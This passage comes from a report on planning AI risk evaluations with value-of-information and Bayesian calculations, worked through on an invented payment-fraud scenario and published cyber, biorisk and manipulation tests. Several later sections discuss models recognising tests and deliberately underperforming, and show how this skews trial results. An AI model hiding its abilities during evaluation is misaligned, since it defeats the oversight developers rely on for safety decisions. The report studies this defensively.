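expected cost with perfect knowledge = (5/6 × $20 million) + (1/6 × $60 million) = $26.7 million

value of perfect knowledge = $30 million − $26.7 million = $3.3 million

A quicker calculation gives the same figure. Without the test, the developer makes the wrong choice one time in six, which costs it $80 million when the right choice would have cost $60 million. One-sixth of that $20 million difference is $3.3 million. *How to Ease the Pain*, a guide to bringing medical tests to market, explains that the value of perfect information sets an upper limit on what further research is worth. The developer can therefore reject any proposed test of this step without studying its design if the test costs more than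 $3.3 million.

The general formula is

V = min E(L) − E(min L)

L is the total loss, which depends on the decision and on the unknown facts. E is the average over those facts, and "min" means choosing the decision with the lowest loss. The decision-maker chooses before learning the facts in the first term and after learning them in the second. *Value of Information*, a statistical paper on deciding where to direct further research, sets out this kind of analysis for any decision that minimises an expected loss.

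Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose a trial raises an alarm in 80% of high cases and 10% of low cases. A correct alarm saves $20 million, as before. A false alarm leads the developer to add the safeguard in the low case, which raises the total cost from $20 million to $30 million ($10 million + $20 million), a loss of $10 million.

gain from correct alarms = 1/6 × 0.8 × $20 million = $2.67 million

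loss from false alarms = 5/6 × 0.1 × $10 million = $0.83 million

value of the test = $2.67 million − $0.83 million = $1.8 million

False alarms matter a lot because low cases are five times as common as high ones. If the trial still caught 80% of high cases but raised false alarms in more than 32% of low ones, an alarm would no longer justify the safeguard, and the trial would be worth nothing. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* points out that a signal can't be worth less than nothing to a sensible user, who can ignore it. But a developer that had promised to act on every alarm couldn't ignore it. With false alarms in half of low cases, that promise would cost this developer $1.5 million on average.

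The value also depends on the rule for making the decision. Suppose the developer must keep the chance of losses above $50 million below 5%. The invented model currently puts that chance at one in six, so the developer has to add the safeguard, at an expected total of $35 million. If it runs the trial and gets no alarm, the chance of the high case falls to about 4%:

(1/6 × 0.2) ÷ (1/6 × 0.2 + 5/6 × 0.9) = 0.043

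The developer can now leave the safeguard out. If it adds the safeguard only after an alarm, its expected total cost is $28.2 million, and the same trial is worth $6.8 million. Strict limits can therefore make testing more valuable to a developer, because a reliable negative result lets the developer avoid an expensive precaution.

An analyst can make a similar calculation for quantities that nobody can test in advance. If the number of attempts in the invented example could only be 60 or 200, an average of 100 would imply a 2/7 chance of 200. In that high case, the safeguard would reduce the total cost from $60 million to $50 million, so knowing the number would be worth 2/7 × $10 million, or about $2.9 million. That is nearly as much as perfect knowledge of the step the developer can test would be worth. This is a good reason to pay for monitoring fraud after release, or to start with a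 small release.

### Working out what a result would mean before running the test

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) considers what two hypothetical test results would imply before the tests are run, whereas developers have often run expensive trials first and debated the implications afterwards. The report covers attacks that cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths, carried out by individuals or groups of up to five people acting without a state or terrorist organisation. In the first hypothetical result, a randomised trial finds that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory from about 1% to 11%. In the second, expert judges rate the attack plans that such graduates produce with AI as satisfactory.

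Righetti put these results through a model with six parameters: the number of people in each of three groups, the share who could do the laboratory work, the share who would get past operational obstacles, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. Before any added safeguards, the central estimates changed as follows:

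| Estimate | Baseline | If both results occurred |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out the work | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of such an epidemic per year | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The number of capable people rises about elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, largely because the model assumes the newly capable people are less likely to attempt an attack than biologists with doctorates. The 12,000 extra expected deaths a year are equivalent to about $100 billion at the value US authorities place on preventing a death. Righetti concludes that this would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A developer using that definition would know, before recruiting anyone for the trial, that a ten-point result should affect its decision. It could also run smaller effects through the model to find the smallest one the trial needs to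 detect.

The uncertainty is very large, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for the yearly chance after both results. Six specialists and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the chance rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their median estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. They had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, so their broad agreement is weaker support than agreement among independent estimates would be. The larger panel in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* also expected a severalfold increase, though for different tests and a different definition of an epidemic.

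Righetti judged the evidence strongest on the number of people and the severity of epidemics, and weakest on how many people would try and whether known viruses would spread. A trial of laboratory skills can't settle either weak point. Righetti had to assume that the AI model's help would double the share of graduates willing to try, because people might be more tempted by something they could do. Even a perfect trial would therefore leave a wide range of estimates, and a developer should allow for that when it works out what the trial is worth.

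Righetti also found that changing one parameter at a time could be misleading, because two changes together could be far more dangerous than either alone. When only the graduates' laboratory success rate rose, even to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When only their willingness to attack rose, to one person in a million per year, expected deaths stayed below 33,000. With both changes, expected deaths exceeded 100,000.

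The same thing happens in the invented fraud example if groups make more attempts when the fraud works better, so that harm is either $16 million or $160 million and averages exactly $40 million. The developer now has no reason to prefer either choice. Perfect knowledge would let it pay $16 million in the low case and $80 million + $20 million = $100 million in the high case:

expected cost = (5/6 × $16 million) + (1/6 × $100 million) = $30 million

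value of perfect knowledge = $40 million − $30 million = $10 million

Testing the same step is now up to three times as valuable, because a bad result would also raise the estimated number of attempts. After the simple ranking, an analyst should therefore repeat the calculation for the one or two pairs of parameters most likely to rise together.

### Cost, delay and testing in tiers

The invented trial is worth $1.8 million before costs. If it costs $1 million to run, the net value is about $800,000. Delay reduces this further. Suppose the AI model will be on the market for a year, and the developer releases it without the safeguard while testing continues. A trial that takes six months can affect only half the year's harm, so it is worth half as much, or $920,000 before costs. A cruder test that took two weeks, caught 70% of high cases and raised false alarms in 15% of low ones would be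 worth slightly more:

full-year value = (1/6 × 0.7 × $20 million) − (5/6 × 0.15 × $10 million) = $1.08 million

value after two weeks' delay = $1.08 million × 50/52 = $1.04 million

If the developer delayed the release until the trial finished, nobody could misuse the AI model in the meantime, but honest customers would also have to wait. The analyst should then count the benefits those customers lose as a drawback of the test.

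Toxicologists face the same choice when they test chemicals. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* separates the value of "immediate" perfect information from the value of a real test, which takes time and leaves some doubt. *A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty* compares five hypothetical toxicity tests by their cost per correct regulatory decision. Making a test five times cheaper or faster could matter more to the choice than making it five times more precise. Precision became about as important when regulators had to choose between several actions based on small differences in risk. The AI developer in the invented example has only one safeguard to accept or reject, so a quick, rough test may be enough. If it had to choose among five safeguards, it would probably need a more precise test.

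After choosing a benchmark, the developer may not need to run all of its tasks. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) studies ways to pick 10%, 20% or 50% of the tasks in ten benchmarks, to estimate an AI agent's overall success rate or to find its failures early. This can make a benchmark less expensive to run, but it doesn't help decide whether the benchmark is relevant to the risk.

Cost also affects the order of testing. Murray and colleagues consider red-teaming (attempts by experts to draw harmful behaviour out of a model) and trials with human participants more comprehensive than benchmarks. But both take a lot of work, and their results apply to one model and soon go out of date. Benchmarks are cheap, and evaluators can repeat them on each new model. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research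 Centre, recommends testing in tiers. A model goes through the rigorous and costly safety evaluations only if it passes a set level of capability or its developer intends it for high-risk uses.

Developers can use value of information to judge when tiers are worthwhile. In the invented example, suppose a $50,000 benchmark flags 95% of high cases and 40% of low ones, and the developer runs the $1 million trial only after a flag. If the two tests' errors are independent, together they catch 76% of high cases and raise false alarms in 4% of low ones.

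value before costs = (1/6 × 0.76 × $20 million) − (5/6 × 0.04 × $10 million) = $2.2 million

expected cost of testing = $50,000 + 0.49 × $1 million = $540,000

The net value is about $1.7 million, twice that of running the trial every time. The saving depends on the benchmark rarely missing a dangerous model. If it flagged only half of the high cases, the net value would fall to about $500,000, and the developer would do better to skip the benchmark and always run the trial. A good first tier therefore misses very few dangerous models, even though it raises many false alarms.

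The assumption of independent mistakes can also fail. A model that recognises tests and hides its abilities might pass both tiers. Vanschoren points out that capability triggers can also miss a model that falls short of the leading models in general ability but still shows a particular dangerous tendency. The trigger for high-risk uses catches some of these models. A developer can catch more by choosing first-tier tests that match the steps in its risk model, instead of using a general score, and by putting a few unflagged models through the full trial to see how much the first-tier tests miss.

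### Looking for what the model leaves out

The main objection to this procedure is that it can find only what the risk model already contains. If nobody has thought of a danger, there is no range to vary for it and no test to rank. Vanschoren similarly criticises fixed benchmarks because they may miss unforeseen harms and skilled adversaries may get round them. A risk model can make the problem worse over time, because each round of testing adds evidence only about the steps it lists, so the model looks better supported even though its gaps remain.

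This objection is right, but it's a reason to add open-ended testing, not to change how the planned tests are chosen. In open-ended testing, people explore what an AI model can do without a fixed list of tasks. Vanschoren recommends red-teaming by human experts for this purpose, along with monitoring after release, and European rules require some developers to do some open-ended testing. It is harder to decide how much of the budget it should get.

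A break-even calculation is one place to start. In the invented example, imagine that the AI model might open up a new route to fraud that adds $100 million of harm a year, and that the same safeguard would halve this harm too. If the developer knew about the route, it would add the safeguard, which would cut the expected total cost from $130 million to $85 million and save $45 million. Suppose that $500,000 of open-ended testing would find such a route half the time. If q is the chance that the route exists, the testing pays when

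q × 0.5 × $45 million > $500,000

This is true when q is above 2.2%. Nobody can estimate q with much confidence, but the developer only has to decide whether it is clearly below 2.2%. That would be hard to claim for a new kind of model with new tools, but it might be reasonable for a minor update to a model that people have used for a year.

After that, past experience can help set the share for open-ended work. A developer can review the serious problems found in its earlier models, including those users reported after release, and count how many were outside the risk model at the time. A small share may be enough if planned tests could have found nearly all of them, but a share of 5% is hard to defend if a third were outside the risk model.

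The developer can also use the results to decide when to stop. One way to do this is with the Good–Turing estimate, which can show how much a survey of species has probably missed. Suppose a red team in the invented example records 40 problems, and six of them are the only one of their kind. The chance that the next problem will be of a new kind is then about 6 ÷ 40, or 15%, which suggests that the team should continue. If there were just one such problem in the 40, the chance would be about 2.5%, and the money might be better spent elsewhere. The estimate assumes that the team keeps searching in the same way. Fraud investigators might quickly find problems that software engineers would always miss, so a low figure may just mean that it's time to bring in different people.

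Some of the testers should work without seeing the risk model, because its list of steps would influence where they look. The developer should also keep their share of the budget out of the ranking procedure. A manager who compares tests item by item will tend to cut the open-ended work first, because most open-ended tests lack the calculated value that planned tests have.

A finding from open-ended testing usually shows what can happen but not how often it would. The analyst can use it to add a scenario to the risk model or widen the range of an existing parameter, and then work out whether a planned test of the new danger is worth running.

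## Designing an evaluation around a step in the scenario

In the invented fraud example, the developer has chosen to test step two, in which a fraud group gets a company's staff to accept it as their supplier. The risk model uses the share of attempts that succeed, so the developer has to start from that figure when working out the details of the test. A plan to "test whether the model helps with phishing" would be too vague. One tester might count the deceptive emails the AI model agrees to write, while another might ask colleagues how convincing the emails look, and neither would measure how often the attempts succeed.

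### The test specification

A test specification is a written plan that settles, before anyone sees a result, what a test will measure and what the developer will do about it. For step two of the invented example, it might look like this:

| Part of the specification | Choice in the invented example |
|---|---|
| Claim to test | A fraud group using the AI model gets staff to accept it as the supplier in fewer than 20% of attempts |
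| Simulated user | Pairs of people with experience in sales or accounts, matched to investigators' descriptions of typical fraud groups |
| Tools and time | The AI model, a search engine, an email account and a file of correct facts about a fictional company; four hours per attempt |
| Safeguards | Those the released version would have anyway, without the new one the developer is considering |
| Comparison group | Similar pairs with the same file, search engine and time, but no AI model |
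| Measure | Share of attempts in which an accounts clerk deals with the sender as the supplier within two working days |
| Result that changes the decision | A success rate above 0.20, which leads the developer to add the new safeguard |

The clerks are volunteers who have agreed to a study of office work that may involve deception, and no real money changes hands.

The pass mark comes from the risk model, in which expected harm is $200 million multiplied by the success rate at step two. The safeguard becomes worthwhile when expected harm reaches $40 million. Murray and colleagues want risk models to support claims that link test scores to expected harm in this way. For example, if an AI model scores above some mark on a benchmark, an analyst can be 90% confident that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion.

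The pass mark changes when other estimates change. If a separate test showed that AI-written replies raised the chance of payment approval from 0.25 to 0.30, expected harm would be $240 million multiplied by the rate at step two, and the pass mark would fall to about 0.17. The developer should recalculate the pass mark just before the test and keep it fixed until all the results are in.

The simulated user has to resemble the attacker in the scenario, because the same AI model can help one kind of person and hinder another. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes outside tests of whether the model could assist with chemical and biological harm. The testers found that it might save technically trained users time, but that it gave less trained users little help and sometimes left them worse off. They would have reached a different conclusion if they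 had tested only one of these groups.

Each pair in the invented trial receives a file of facts because the estimate for step two applies only to groups that have already succeeded at step one. If the pairs did their own research, the test would count failures at step one a second time. The trial measures only whether the clerk accepts the sender, because whether the company then pays belongs to step three.

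The time limit also has to fit the rest of the risk model. With the AI model, each group makes 100 attempts in 1,000 working hours a year, which allows ten hours for a whole attempt. A pair that spent 40 hours on one company might well succeed more often, but a group working at that pace could make only 25 attempts a year.

The decision determines which safeguards to leave on. The $40 million refers to harm without the new safeguard, so the pairs use a version that lacks it. A developer about to publish a model's weights would instead remove every safeguard that an attacker could remove. If the developer in the invented example also doubts that the new safeguard would halve the harm, it can add a third group that uses the model with the safeguard on. It should then record how often the safeguard interferes with legitimate work, including security work. The Frontier Model Forum points out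 that firms have to weigh how a model's cyber skills help defenders, since many of those skills are useful to both attackers and defenders.

Even when the pass mark is a fixed rate, a comparison group is useful, mainly because it shows how far the test departs from real life. In the risk model, the success rate without AI is 0.10. Suppose the comparison group's success rate is only 0.05, perhaps because the clerks suspect a trick, and the rate for pairs with the AI model is 0.15. That is below the pass mark. But the AI model has tripled the success rate, and three times the real baseline is 0.30, well above the pass mark. Multiplying the odds instead of the rate gives about 0.27 and leads to the same decision. The two adjustments can sometimes lead to different decisions, so the specification should name one in advance.

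### What 200 attempts can show

Suppose the comparison group in the invented trial matches the baseline of 0.10, so no adjustment is needed, and the pairs with the AI model succeed in 30 of 200 attempts. The observed rate, p, is 0.15. With n attempts, the approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = 0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200) = 0.15 ± 0.05

This gives a range of 0.10 to 0.20, or $20 million to $40 million of expected harm. The upper end is roughly at the pass mark. Wilson's method, a more accurate formula for proportions, gives 0.107 to 0.206, so the choice of formula determines whether the pass mark lies inside the interval. The result modestly favours leaving the safeguard out.

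| Attempts in the invented trial | Successes | Approximate 95% interval | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 | 0.04 to 0.26 | $8m to $52m |
| 200 | 30 | 0.10 to 0.20 | $20m to $40m |
| 800 | 120 | 0.125 to 0.175 | $25m to $35m |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many attempts. Even these figures are optimistic if the same people make many of the attempts, because a talented pair will tend to succeed repeatedly. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per pair and ρ is the correlation between attempts by the same pair. If 20 pairs made ten attempts each and the correlation were 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9, so the 200 attempts would be equivalent to about 105 independent ones and the interval would widen to 0.08 to 0.22. Recruiting more pairs would narrow the interval more than asking the same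 pairs for more emails.

The developer also has to decide in advance what to do when the interval includes the pass mark. If it wants the lowest expected cost, it acts on its best estimate, so after 30 successes in 200 (a rate of 0.15) it leaves the safeguard out. If it wants strong evidence that the rate is below 0.20, it can require the whole Wilson interval to lie below 0.20, which means adding the safeguard after 29 or more successes in 200. The two rules therefore lead to opposite decisions on the same 30 successes, and a developer that chose its rule after seeing the result could justify either decision.

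The experts in the invented example expected a rate of either 0.10 or 0.40, and telling these apart takes far fewer attempts. With 40 attempts and an alarm at nine or more successes, the developer would reach the wrong conclusion by chance less than 2% of the time, whichever rate was true. But the trial used earlier to calculate the value of a test missed 20% of high cases and raised false alarms in 10% of low ones. With 200 attempts, errors that frequent would have to come mainly from differences between the test and real fraud.

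### Google DeepMind's tests for cyberattacks

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest published case of building tests from scenarios. The team, at Google DeepMind, drew on more than 12,000 real instances of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of major breaches. From these they selected seven representative kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks on previously unknown software flaws. They then looked for the bottlenecks in each, found tests for those bottlenecks and ran them on a model.

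To find the bottlenecks, they combined Google's records of past attacks with a survey of ten of its offensive security experts. The experts estimated the resources needed to repeat 13 damaging attacks, each divided into seven phases, if a Google security specialist of median skill did the work without AI. A phase counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's total resources. Weaponisation, in which attackers prepare their malicious tools, was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks and took 36% of resources on average. Reconnaissance, or gathering information about the target, was a bottleneck in seven and took 19%.

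These averages come from little data, since only one or two experts made the original estimates for each attack. A single case can also dominate an average. Including the SolarWinds espionage campaign raises the average cost of the final phase, in which attackers carry out what they came to do, from $16,500 to $525,000.

The 10% rule measures effort and the fraud model measures the chance of success, so they can pick out different steps. If AI eliminated the work in a phase that takes 36% of the resources, the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. In the invented example, step two succeeds one time in ten without AI, so an AI model that made success certain would multiply successful frauds by ten, however few hours the step takes. The experts were estimating the cost of successful attacks, so they could easily miss a step that takes little effort but usually fails. Murray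 and colleagues give more weight to likelihood than to cost when looking for bottlenecks, and suggest that likelihood may suit a wider range of risks.

Rodriguez and colleagues ran the tests on 50 capture-the-flag challenges from the private library of Pattern Labs, an outside developer. In each challenge, the model has to complete a hacking task to find a hidden piece of text. Keeping the challenges private lowers the chance that a model has seen the answers in training. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, allowed 30 commands per challenge, solved 11 of the 50. It solved six of the ten easiest, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones.

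The results for each skill were more informative than the total. The model succeeded in 40% of tests of operational security (staying hidden), 30% of tests of malware development, 11% of tests of information gathering, and 6% of tests of exploiting software flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough abilities, and that evaluators had paid too little attention to skills such as avoiding detection.

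The tests don't cover the chosen attacks evenly. Phishing is one of the seven attacks, but none of the challenge types involves a person to deceive. The listed bottlenecks for phishing are researching the target, making the malicious attachment or link, and delivering it. The list omits whether the recipient believes the message, so these tests can't be used to estimate step two of the invented fraud. The framework is also meant to produce a score for how much AI reduces the cost of an attack. Rodriguez and colleagues published success rates and a chart of possible savings, but no formula for calculating the savings from the success rates.

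Google has since had to replace the tests because, by November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro could solve 11 of the 12 hard challenges, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google DeepMind had expected this and had worked with the same outside developer on harder challenges that simulate whole attacks and cover all seven kinds. In preliminary results, Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 new challenges from start to finish. The company concluded that the model had crossed its alert threshold, an early warning, but had not reached the capability level that calls for heightened safeguards.

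An analyst could not have predicted the second result from the first. Raising 11/12 to the fourth power, for an attack with four stages, gives a 71% chance of success, or about nine of the 13 challenges. One reason for the difference is that the new challenges were harder. Another is that Google counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 10 to 200 attempts. A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts has a 98% chance of at least one success in 200. Counting a single success is reasonable when an attacker can retry freely, but it greatly overstates the attacker's chance of success when a failure alerts the victim, as it often would in payment fraud.

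Thirteen failures are also weaker evidence than they look, because a model able to solve 20% of such challenges would still fail all 13 about one time in 18. The tested model is now a year old, and newer ones have since solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test.

Google defines its dangerous level as enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Cybersecurity experts review the test results and judge whether the model has reached that level. The report doesn't give a number of solved challenges that would decide this. Expert judgement can allow for a flawed challenge, which a fixed number can't, but it is harder for outsiders to check. A developer could publish a provisional number and require its experts to explain in writing any decision that departs from it.

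### What each kind of evaluation can measure

A developer could study step two in at least four ways, which differ mainly in how much of the step they include.

| Kind of evaluation | What it could show in the invented example | What it would leave uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Whether the AI model can match a supplier's style and answer questions about an order, over hundreds of cases | Whether a clerk would believe the result |
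| Red-teaming | Whether a skilled person can get convincing help from the model, and how | How often an ordinary fraud group would manage it |
| Human uplift trial | The success rate with and without the AI model | Whether volunteers behave like criminals, and whether the result holds for the next model |
| Simulation | How success varies across thousands of conversations with simulated clerks | Whether real clerks behave like simulated ones |

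Google's assessment of biological and chemical risk from Gemini 3 Pro used several of these together. Multiple-choice questions tested knowledge that an attacker would need but that is not enough to cause harm. Expert red-teamers worked through a scenario stage by stage, looking for help beyond a summary of what the internet offers, and found little apart from time savings. Google also considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices attempted physical laboratory work with either language models or the internet alone.

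The laboratory trial came closest to testing the step itself, because practical skill is hard to test with written questions. But the participants had used older models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Google had to judge how far the results applied to that model's successor.

A developer can get more from a slow trial by also running cheap tests on the same AI model. In the invented example, suppose the model that had a success rate of 0.15 in the trial also scored 60% on a benchmark of supplier emails. If the next model scored 62%, the developer might reasonably rely on the old trial for a while, but if it scored 90%, they would need to repeat the trial. This one pair of results gives the developer a reference point, though it can't show how benchmark scores translate into success with clerks.

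Simulation is most useful for exploring conditions that would be too expensive to try with people. The developer might vary the size of the invoice, the clerk's workload and the length of the correspondence in simulation, then run the human trial under the few conditions that made the most difference. Using simulated clerks to estimate the success rate would be riskier, because a language model playing a clerk may be more suspicious or more trusting than real clerks, and thousands of runs would repeat the same error.

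### Manipulation and the place where the user meets the model

Harmful manipulation is harder to specify than a cyberattack. In a hacking challenge, the model either finds the flag or doesn't. Manipulation works through a person's trust, attention and circumstances, so a description of the step has to include the setting. At a meeting in March 2026, signatories of the EU's Code of Practice discussed evaluation settings that reflect the scenario, including where the user encounters the model.

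Where an AI model is deployed changes what people expect from it. Someone may talk to a companion app every evening for months and come to treat it as a friend. The same person might spend two minutes with a shop's customer-service assistant and distrust everything it recommends. A model with the same abilities could have very different effects in the two products. A specification for manipulation therefore needs extra entries for the product, the length of the relationship and whether the user knows an AI is involved.

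Google DeepMind's assessment of Gemini 3 Pro included a human trial of manipulation with 610 participants recruited online in the UK. In the main comparison, 421 talked with a chatbot that was told to argue for a position and could use manipulative techniques, while 189 read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. The researchers measured opinions before and after, and asked whether participants would donate to a related cause or sign a petition. On most measures, the influence of the versions of Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, differed significantly from that of the flashcards, but the two models did not differ significantly from each other. The results did not come near Google's alert threshold.

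Finding no difference between the two models rules out only a fairly large difference. If the 421 people were split evenly between the models and about 30% in each half signed a petition, a gap of up to about nine percentage points could be due to chance. Whether a gap of that size matters depends on the scenario. It could be decisive in a campaign aimed at millions of voters but trivial in one that needs to win over a single official.

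The comparison group is a more basic problem. Comparing the model with flashcards tests whether a conversation with it works better than a list of arguments. A risk model would usually need a comparison with what a manipulator would otherwise do, such as hiring people to chat with targets or paying for advertisements. If human persuaders are just as effective, the model may mainly make persuasion cheaper. Its effect would then mostly be to increase the number of attempts, which this trial did not measure.

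Google also ran simulated conversations in which one chatbot played a user facing a decision. These simulations and an analysis of the human conversations showed that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers found no evidence that this made it better at changing people's minds. A developer that relied on simulation alone could have wrongly concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was more effective at manipulating people.

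Some of the missing scenarios may come from work for the EU's AI Office. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* describes planned workshops on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which will produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds to guide later evaluations. FAR.AI, the research organisation in charge, will also help model and evaluate manipulation risk. Starting from scenarios should help evaluators decide, before they recruit anyone, which products and users to include.

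### Errors that a larger sample can't fix

Even a trial with 10,000 attempts could give the wrong answer if its conditions differ from those of the scenario. A result's external validity is the extent to which it holds outside the test. It can be low because the testers drew out too little of the AI model's capability, because the setting was artificial, or because the model detected that it was being tested.

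Elicitation means drawing out a model's full abilities. In the study by Rodriguez and colleagues, many failures came from simple errors, such as inventing options for a command, or from repeating small variations on an approach that wasn't working. Better tools and instructions can fix some of these errors without changing the model. Google prompted Gemini 3 Pro to plan and revise its plans, gave it web search and allowed it many more attempts. The rise from one hard challenge solved to 11 may therefore reflect better elicitation as well as a better model.

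Real attackers have months to learn what works, while a test participant may have only a day. In the invented example, suppose fraud investigators think an experienced group would succeed a third more often than the pairs in the trial. A measured rate of 0.15 would then correspond to a real rate of 0.20, so the developer should lower the pass mark for the trial to 0.15. The 30 successes in 200, which had looked mildly reassuring, would be exactly at the limit. Google DeepMind allows for such problems with a safety margin for the limits of its threat modelling and its tests. A developer could also give participants several practice sessions and check whether they are still improving when the trial ends.

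An artificial setting can push results in either direction. If one email in five in the invented trial is fraudulent, the clerks will soon be on their guard, and the success rate will be too low. If they know no real money is at stake, they may be careless, and the success rate will be too high. The comparison group helps with both problems if the setting affects both groups similarly. It would not help if the clerks had learned to look for clumsy language, because they would then catch more of the emails written without AI than of those written with it.

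Test environments can also contain flaws that real targets lack. Gemini 3 Pro solved two of its 11 hard challenges by an unintended shortcut. Google's experts read the records of both attempts, judged that the model could probably have succeeded in the intended way, and counted them as solved. Without the records, the experts could not have known whether the score reflected the skill the challenges were meant to test. Evaluators should examine a sample of failures just as closely, since a broken tool can make a capable model look harmless.

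Test recognition is harder to correct because the error may depend on the model's own behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that test recognition is increasing, and developers now examine it in their risk assessments. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

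Even occasional underperformance could change a decision. In the invented example, suppose the AI model would give fraud groups a real success rate of 0.25, but recognises half of the trial's attempts as tests and gives no useful help in those. The pairs would then succeed at the baseline rate of 0.10 half the time:

measured success rate = ½ × 0.25 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.175

The developer would leave the safeguard out even though the real rate is above the pass mark. Running more attempts would only make the developer more confident in the wrong figure.

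A human trial is somewhat harder for the model to recognise as a test, because the pairs write their own requests and the model receives roughly what a real fraud group would send. A capture-the-flag exercise is much easier to recognise, since it tells the model to look for a flag. Even in the human trial, a model with web search might notice that the supplier and the customer have no presence online. The developer can run one version with obvious signs of a test and one without, and see whether the model's help gets worse when the signs are there. It can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but finding none is only weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the test, because it may do so without writing it down.

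Developers can also check the trial's result against real use. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at a meeting of the Code's signatories on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information on models' real-world use and behaviour could support risk assessment and complement pre-release tests. If a model helped customers with supplier emails much more capably than it helped the pairs in the trial, the developer would have a strong reason to distrust the trial's result.

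## Revising the model after test results and after release

The trial in the invented fraud example ends either with an alarm or without one. Before it, the experts gave a one-in-six chance (17%) to the high case, in which the AI model raises a fraud group's chance of entering the correspondence credibly from 0.10 to 0.40. Bayes' rule, a standard formula in probability theory, shows how far the result should move that estimate:

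P(high | alarm) = P(high) × P(alarm | high) ÷ [P(high) × P(alarm | high) + P(low) × P(alarm | low)]

The vertical bar means "given". The trial raises an alarm in 80% of high cases and 10% of low ones, so

P(high | alarm) = (1/6 × 0.8) ÷ (1/6 × 0.8 + 5/6 × 0.1) = 0.62

If the trial raises no alarm, the chance of the high case falls to about 4%. Expected harm is $80 million in the high case and $20 million in the low one, which gives

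after an alarm: 0.62 × $80 million + 0.38 × $20 million = $57 million

after no alarm: 0.043 × $80 million + 0.957 × $20 million = $23 million

The safeguard pays for itself when expected harm is above $40 million, so the developer adds it only after an alarm.

Odds make the arithmetic quicker. The high case starts at odds of 1 to 5. An alarm is eight times as likely in the high case as in the low one, so its likelihood ratio is 8 and it moves the odds to 8 to 5. The safeguard becomes worthwhile once the odds reach 1 to 2, so any result with a likelihood ratio above 2.5 would justify it.

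The two new estimates, weighted by how likely each result is, average $30 million, the same as the estimate before the trial. A developer that is confident its tests will lower the estimate should already have a lower estimate, unless it has chosen tests that can only give reassuring results.

Bayes' rule only moves belief between the cases the analyst has listed. Suppose the pairs using the AI model in the invented trial succeed in 50 of 200 attempts, a rate of 0.25. That would be a surprising result in either case, but much more so in the low one, so the rule makes the high case almost certain and puts expected harm near $80 million. Yet a rate of 0.25 implies only $50 million. The two-case model is wrong, and the analyst should replace it with one that allows any rate, such as the beta distribution that Murray and colleagues use for probabilities. Two numbers, a and b, set its shape:

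new mean = (a + successes) ÷ (a + b + attempts)

With a = 3 and b = 17, the starting mean is still 0.15, and the experts' opinion carries the same weight as 20 attempts. After the trial, the mean is 53 ÷ 220 = 0.24, and expected harm is about $48 million.

### Doubt about the test

All of this assumes that the trial works as described. The clerks might have guessed what the study was about, or the AI model might have recognised the test. An analyst can account for these doubts in the calculation by changing the probability of an alarm in each case.

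| Belief about the invented trial | Chance of the high case after an alarm | Expected harm after an alarm | Chance of the high case after no alarm | Expected harm after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It works as described | 62% | $57m | 4% | $23m |
| One chance in four that the result is a coin toss | 42% | $45m | 6% | $24m |
| One chance in two that the result is a coin toss | 30% | $38m | 9% | $25m |
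| One chance in two that a dangerous model hides its ability | 47% | $48m | 11% | $27m |

In the last row, a model that hides its ability sets off alarms only as often as a harmless one would. In the third row, expected harm stays below $40 million even after an alarm, so the developer would do without the safeguard whatever the result. A trial that cannot change the developer's decision is not worth running. The developer should write down its doubts and the pass mark before the trial.

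Repeating a doubtful test helps less than it seems to. If the trial's errors were independent, a second run without an alarm would cut the chance of the high case from 4% to 1%. But a model that hid its ability in the first run would probably hide it in the second. In the last row of the table, a second run without an alarm lowers the chance only from 11% to between 9% and 10%. A different kind of test, one harder for the model to recognise, would be a better use of resources.

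### Monitoring as a test of the risk model

After a trial without an alarm, the invented estimate of $23 million still depends on each group making 100 attempts a year. Expected harm rises in proportion to attempts, so it reaches $40 million when

attempts per group = 100 × $40 million ÷ $22.6 million = 177

That figure triggers a new assessment. If the assessment and the new safeguard would take four months, and attempts could grow by 5% a month, the developer should start work when attempts reach about 146.

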